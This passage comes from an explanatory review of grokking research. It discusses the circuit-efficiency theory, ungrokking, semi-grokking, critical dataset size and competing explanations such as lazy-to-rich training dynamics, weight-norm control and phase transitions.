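The averaging makes the band hard to interpret, because an average accuracy of 50% could come from 11 half-generalized networks or from a mix of perfect networks and complete failures. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports the second pattern on other arithmetic tasks, with "little intermediate behavior per seed". When networks were trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs to (a·b + c·d) mod 10, 4 of 10 runs grokked. Those runs lasted at most 1,500 epochs, so they could not have shown plateaus like the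 ones that appeared after millions of epochs. Huang and colleagues show several plateaus at intermediate accuracy in one network of width 32 trained on 3,000 pairs, so at least part of their band is semi-grokking.

Limited training time could also produce the trend with width. In modular division, Song and Ye found that the number of epochs needed to generalize is roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −1.1, so doubling a network's parameters about halves the number of epochs. If narrow and wide networks train for equally long, the narrow ones may need more data to generalize in that time. Huang and colleagues inferred which circuit dominated from test accuracy alone and did not measure either circuit's efficiency, so their results cannot distinguish slow learning from a higher critical size.

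Their framework did lead to a successful prediction of its own. As networks get wider, they can memorize more examples but need fewer to generalize. A very narrow network cannot memorize its whole training set, so it has to learn some of the rule to reduce its loss. A somewhat wider one can memorize everything without learning the rule, and an even wider one groks. With 2,600 pairs, test accuracy rose with width at first, fell to zero at widths from 24 to 40, and then rose again. Researchers call this pattern double descent because test error falls twice. With 4,000 pairs or more, the dip disappeared.

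Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical size and deepen the dip in accuracy. They tested this by training on (a + b)² mod 113 with 3,000 pairs. At a width of 24, accuracy fell to zero, which had not happened for plain addition with the same number of pairs.

The size of network needed also depends on what else it has to learn. When the same group mixed 3,000 addition pairs with at least as many subtraction problems that had random answers, networks typically had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on addition than when they were trained on addition alone. The random answers follow no rule, so the network has to keep memorizing them however efficient its addition circuit is.

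Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite trend in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*. They trained small transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using 10 to 100% of the training reviews. As the width rose from 16 to 256, the networks needed more data to reach 80% test accuracy, and adding layers had a similar effect.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Zhu and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest dataset that gives a chosen test accuracy, regardless of whether two circuits are equally efficient. Film reviews also have no exact rule comparable to modular addition. The best accuracy was about 87%, and guessing gives 50%, so a dataset that gives 78% counts as below the critical size even though the network has learned a good deal that generalizes.

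The cause of the delay probably differs as well. To induce grokking on reviews, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the network's initial parameters by 10 and used a weak weight decay of 0.01. At their learning rate, weight decay shrinks each parameter by one part in 100,000 per step, so weight decay alone would take about 230,000 steps to undo the enlargement. The network generalized after about 350,000 steps. Much of the delay may therefore come from the enlarged parameters, whereas in modular addition the rotation mechanism forms slowly even without them. Zhu and colleagues describe their setting and phenomenon as "completely different" from those of the 2023 paper. Because so much differs at once, their experiments cannot show which difference reverses the trend.

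Their results on modular addition are much closer to Varma's. A transformer of width 128 grokked fully with 2,000 pairs but stayed below 50% accuracy with 1,000 or 1,500. However, it needed only about 3,500 steps, while some of Varma's networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs on similar amounts of data.

Song and Ye asked how large a network must be to show delayed generalization at all, rather than how much data it needs. They gave every network half of the possible pairs, far more than the amounts at which semi-grokking appeared, so the small networks that generalized without delay were not below a critical dataset size. Many of these networks could have memorized more data than they were given, so the result is also evidence against Huang and colleagues' use of memorization capacity as the boundary for grokking.

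More data slows memorization, so the network must be larger for memorization to come before generalization. Song and Ye calculated from trends they had fitted for moduli up to 139 that no network of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168, where half of the table is more than 14,000 pairs. This cutoff was approximate, since they still found five cases of consistent grokking at moduli between 173 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, however, every network size they tried had at least one seed that generalized without delay.

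## What the results imply for theories of generalization

By 2023 researchers had proposed several reasons why a network might generalize late, and all of them fitted the basic grokking curve. They differ on what should happen when a grokked network loses most of its data, or when a network trains near the critical dataset size. A reader asked Shah which of the rival explanations could have made the same predictions as his group's, and he went through four:

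| Explanation | Why generalization comes late | Ungrokking | Semi-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation learning | The network takes a long time to find a useful internal arrangement of the inputs | Contradicts it | No prediction |
| Scale at initialization | The parameters start out too large and take a long time to shrink | No prediction | Contradicts it, if initial scale is the decisive factor |
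| Loss spikes | Sudden instabilities in training push the network to a better solution | No prediction | No prediction |
| Random walk | The network drifts among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalizes | Contradicts it, if the drift stops there | Contradicts it, if the drift stops there |

If the drift doesn't stop at the generalizing solution, a grokked network should eventually stop generalizing even if its training data doesn't change. Shah said this did not happen in the group's experiments, although they often trained for much longer than grokking took. Prakash and Martin later found that networks trained without weight decay did stop generalizing, so Shah's evidence applies only to training with weight decay.

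The reader had asked because a successful prediction favors a theory only if the result was less likely under rival theories. Shah replied that people with limited computing power have to work with partial hypotheses, which make predictions about a few questions and none about the rest. On this view, a missing prediction doesn't refute an explanation. The reader thought an explanation of grokking should still lose some credit for making no prediction about a closely related effect, unless its details were still being worked out. Shah said this was what he meant, and agreed that it is useful to know where a hypothesis makes no prediction.

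Shah's argument against representation learning, a competitor to his own theory, is open to dispute. He reasoned that, on that theory, a grokked network already has the right representation, so removing examples should do no harm. But Varma and colleagues describe the theory as one in which a network generalizes perfectly once it has enough data to determine the right structure. A defender could answer that the network also needs the data to keep that structure. Varma was more cautious in his interview with Filan, calling the theory "a little bit incompatible" with ungrokking.

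### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to the circuit-efficiency theory is that networks can grok without weight decay, even while their parameter norm rises. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) gave an example in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, a month after the DeepMind paper. They used plain gradient descent to train a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23. The network generalized late, and its norm increased during training.

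They proposed that grokking happens when a network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and only later learns new ones. In the early, "lazy" phase, the output for an input x stays close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the random initial parameters, w for the current ones, and the gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the parameters. The network behaves like a linear model built on whatever features it happened to start with. If those features suit the task badly, it can fit the training examples without getting new ones right. It generalizes once it enters the "rich" phase and its features change.

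To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it could remove the delay. The method also worked in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

The result fits well with one part of the circuit-efficiency theory, because a lazy start could explain why generalizing circuits are slow to learn. It explains ungrokking less well. Kumar and colleagues expect grokking only in a middle range of dataset sizes, but they give no precise account of the sample size required. A shift from fixed to learned features also gives no obvious reason why a network would later lose good features.

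A rising norm does not by itself refute the efficiency idea, because under cross-entropy without weight decay the logits can keep growing too. Kumar's example is harder to dismiss because it used squared error, which gives each output a fixed target, so enlarging the logits indefinitely would not keep lowering the loss.

*When Data Falls Short* (November 2025) makes the same objection using distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities that a trained teacher network assigns to all the answers. The teacher had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. With 20% of the pairs, networks trained without a teacher failed to generalize in 30,000 iterations, while those with a teacher generalized quickly, even without weight decay, as their norm rose.

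The 20% dataset is smaller than what the paper calls the critical size, but probably not smaller than the size at which memorizing and generalizing are equally efficient. It contains about 2,290 pairs, and one of Varma's networks eventually generalized from only 1,532 pairs of a slightly larger table, though this took millions of epochs. The threshold in the distillation experiments therefore seems to reflect limited training time, and the teacher shortened the delay before generalization.

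Distillation also changes the task, because a student that memorizes must store a whole set of probabilities for each pair, which may require a larger parameter norm than storing one answer. If so, the efficiency theory itself would predict a lower critical dataset size, though nobody appears to have measured this. The experiments also do not show ordinary grokking without weight decay, since networks trained on 30% of the pairs with neither a teacher nor weight decay did not grok within 15,000 iterations.

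Varma and colleagues called their theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. They considered the explanation incomplete but not wrong. They thought that at least one other effect probably also favors the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of grokking depends on both effects combined. Weakening weight decay would then slow grokking without preventing it.

They name as a candidate the implicit regularization of gradient descent, its tendency to prefer some solutions without any explicit penalty. For some kinds of network, mathematicians have shown that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards solutions whose correct logits exceed the wrong ones by a large margin relative to the parameter norm. This is close to efficiency in Varma's sense, and it can operate while the total norm grows. But it would not apply to Kumar's squared-error network, so the reply still needs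 some other effect for that case.

### Holding the norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested in June 2026 whether the norm has to fall before a network can grok. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59. Left alone, it grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. In other runs, they waited until the network had memorized the data and then rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the total norm at a chosen value. The network grokked at every value they tried:

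| Norm held at | Relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

Over most of this range the delay grew exponentially, roughly doubling for each additional 10% of norm. None of the networks held at a norm of 71.0 grokked within 20,000 steps. Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded from runs of that length that a high norm prevents grokking. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back to its usual course.

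The experiment shows that the norm strongly affects when this network groks, but that grokking does not require the total norm to fall. This result is compatible with circuit efficiency. When the total norm is fixed, a network trained with cross-entropy can still lower its loss by shifting norm from the memorizing circuit to a more efficient generalizing one, which produces larger logits for the same norm. The rescaling allowed such a shift, but Truong and colleagues did not measure or manipulate the circuits, so they cannot tell whether it happened.

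They also did not test ungrokking. One could take a grokked network, hold its norm fixed, and continue training it with most of its data removed. The efficiency theory predicts that the network would still return to memorization if the remaining dataset were small enough, even though weight decay could no longer shrink its norm.

The effect of the weight norm on timing also depends on the architecture. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network, no single weight norm controlled the timing. Without layer normalization, the exponential delay returned and was about twice as sensitive to the norm as in the simpler network.

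### Changing the landscape by changing the data

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, explains ungrokking without comparing the norms of two circuits. He analyzes a two-layer network trained with squared error. At first only the output layer learns much, fitting the training answers with the hidden layer's random features. Once it does so, the gradient reaching the hidden layer carries information about the answers, and each hidden unit begins to climb an "energy" landscape:

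E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖².

Here X contains the training inputs, Y the correct answers (shifted so that they average zero), w the unit's weights, and σ its activation function. The energy is high when the unit's responses correlate strongly with the answers, and the features that units learn are its local peaks.

With the whole table for addition modulo an odd number M, every peak is a single frequency, as in the rotation mechanism. Tian proves that a random sample keeps these peaks if its size is at least of the order of M log M. The network therefore needs a smaller fraction of the table as M grows, and his experiments show the same trend. If the data are too few or too uneven, the peaks can correspond to memorized pairs instead.

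On Tian's account, ungrokking happens because removing data changes the energy landscape of a network that has already learned the rule. The old peaks disappear or shift, and further training moves the weights to peaks that correspond to memorization. Weight decay does not appear in the energy formula and mainly affects how fast the hidden layer learns, so the theory also fits the finding that final accuracy after ungrokking hardly depended on the strength of the decay.

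The explanation is less complete for intermediate datasets. Tian links semi-grokking to a region where generalizing and memorizing peaks coexist. When networks were trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalizing features, while 0.005 led to memorizing features with higher energy. But each of these runs led to one kind of feature, and semi-grokking requires a mixture. A mixture might arise if some hidden units reached generalizing peaks and others reached memorizing ones. Tian's proof that all peaks can be memorizing ones also covers only the extreme case in which every training example has the same answer.

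Tian's theory differs from Varma's on what ungrokking restores. Tian distinguishes the early memorization in grokking, which uses random features, from the memorization that occurs when data are scarce, after the hidden layer has learned. On this view, ungrokking would lead to a different kind of memorization from the one the network began with. Comparing the hidden features before grokking and after ungrokking could test this.

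Physicists have offered a related explanation based on first-order phase transitions, such as water turning into vapor, in which two states can both be stable near the transition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, found that adding data can take a network from a state in which no neurons specialize in the target's features to one in which all do. A mixed state, in which only some neurons have specialized, lies between the two and persists over a range of conditions, so partial learning would not require a perfect balance. The connection to semi-grokking is only suggestive, because the theory averages over all possible inputs in a way that removes the gap between training and test performance.

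Competing stable states could also explain why the critical size depends on the starting point. Varma's randomly initialized networks needed about twice as much data as grokked ones to end at the same accuracy. Physical systems behave similarly near a first-order transition. Pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until something triggers freezing. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately trapped networks in a similar way in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. Their three-layer linear networks took about 10 epochs to learn both features of a simple task from random initialization. Networks that started in a state with only one feature stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly.

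Random noise from training on small batches of data drove these escapes, and the waiting time grew exponentially as the noise fell. This noise cannot fully explain grokking, because Truong's networks grokked without it, training on all their data at every step. Ersoy and Wiesner also varied the strength of regularization, not the amount of data, and their linear networks could not memorize the training set. Their experiments show that trapping can cause long delays, but not that it caused the plateaus in semi-grokking.

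### Is parameter norm the right measure?

These alternatives weaken the case that ungrokking supports parameter-norm efficiency in particular. The basic result fits any theory in which scarce data make memorization the preferred solution. In 2023, Xander Davies and two colleagues proposed an explanation with the same three ingredients as Varma's, except that they attributed the preference for the generalizing circuit to "inductive biases" in general rather than to norm.

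Efficiency could also be measured in hidden units. Tian shows that about 2M units are enough to implement addition modulo M in his model, whereas memorization takes one unit for each pair. For addition modulo 113, the rule takes 224 units and memorizing the full table takes 12,769. Memorization therefore uses fewer units only below 224 training pairs, far fewer than the 800 to 1,000 at which Varma's grokked transformers lost part of their accuracy. The two networks are too different for this gap to count against measuring efficiency in units, but it shows how the location of the threshold could help to distinguish the theories.

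Training with different penalties would provide another test. According to Truong and colleagues, other researchers have produced grokking with penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights, while the ordinary parameter norm often grew. If a network memorizes whenever that incurs a smaller penalty than generalizing, whatever the penalty, then replacing weight decay with a sparsity penalty should generally move the ungrokking threshold. For now, the evidence specific to norm comes mainly from the direct efficiency measurements, which are subject to the doubts about random labels.

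### Beyond modular arithmetic

Varma and colleagues suggested that their theory might help explain why large networks generalize on real data even though they can memorize training data with random labels. With weight decay and a large enough dataset, networks may generalize because learning a general rule requires a smaller parameter norm than memorizing many individual examples.

In language-model research, Singh and colleagues found that transformers trained without weight decay can first learn to use information in their current input and later switch to relying on information stored in their weights. With weight decay, the first ability remained strong. Varma's group hypothesized that this ability is a generalizing algorithm that weight decay preserves because it is efficient, but they did not test this.

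In realistic networks, many circuits contribute different skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic. No single circuit gets all the training data right, so efficiency is harder to define. The explanation of a sharp transition also requires a gap between a cluster of memorizing circuits and a cluster of generalizing ones. If circuits of intermediate efficiency and generality fill that gap, a network may improve gradually.

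Varma expected semi-grokking to be very hard to find in realistic settings because it would require two distinct families of circuits with nearly equal efficiency and no useful circuits between them. Training would also have to find both families in time. Shah expected the other effects to occur in larger networks too, though perhaps at different dataset sizes.

Looking for ungrokking where grokking does not depend on weight decay could extend the theory further, but this proposal is untested. Varma suggested to Filan that a circuit's efficiency might also lie in using little of a network's capacity or in withstanding interference from other circuits. He cautioned that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary for every measure of efficiency.

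In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar (2025) argue that there is little evidence that grokking and several similar effects occur in real applications. They see little point in solving each as an isolated puzzle, but think such effects can help researchers refine broader theories. By that standard, the value of the 2023 work depends on whether circuit efficiency can explain networks that do not grok.

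After the paper appeared, Shah said that the group was moving on. He said the project had taken longer than expected and was "less useful for alignment than we hoped". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He was not very surprised. He expected that only some projects in the science of deep learning would pay off, or that the field would need significant progress before it helped with practical proposals.

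Varma was more positive in 2024, when he called the theory "pretty fruitful" and said that he kept thinking of new predictions. One concerns the small gap that can remain between training and test performance after grokking. If logits grow slowly enough with parameter norm, the memorizing circuit should keep some weight even on large datasets, and the measured efficiencies of the two circuits should predict the size of the gap. Varma said that a small gap does occur, but many theories could explain that. Predicting its size would be much stronger evidence, but would require a better account of how logits depend on parameter norm than the power law, which the group's measurements seemed to contradict.
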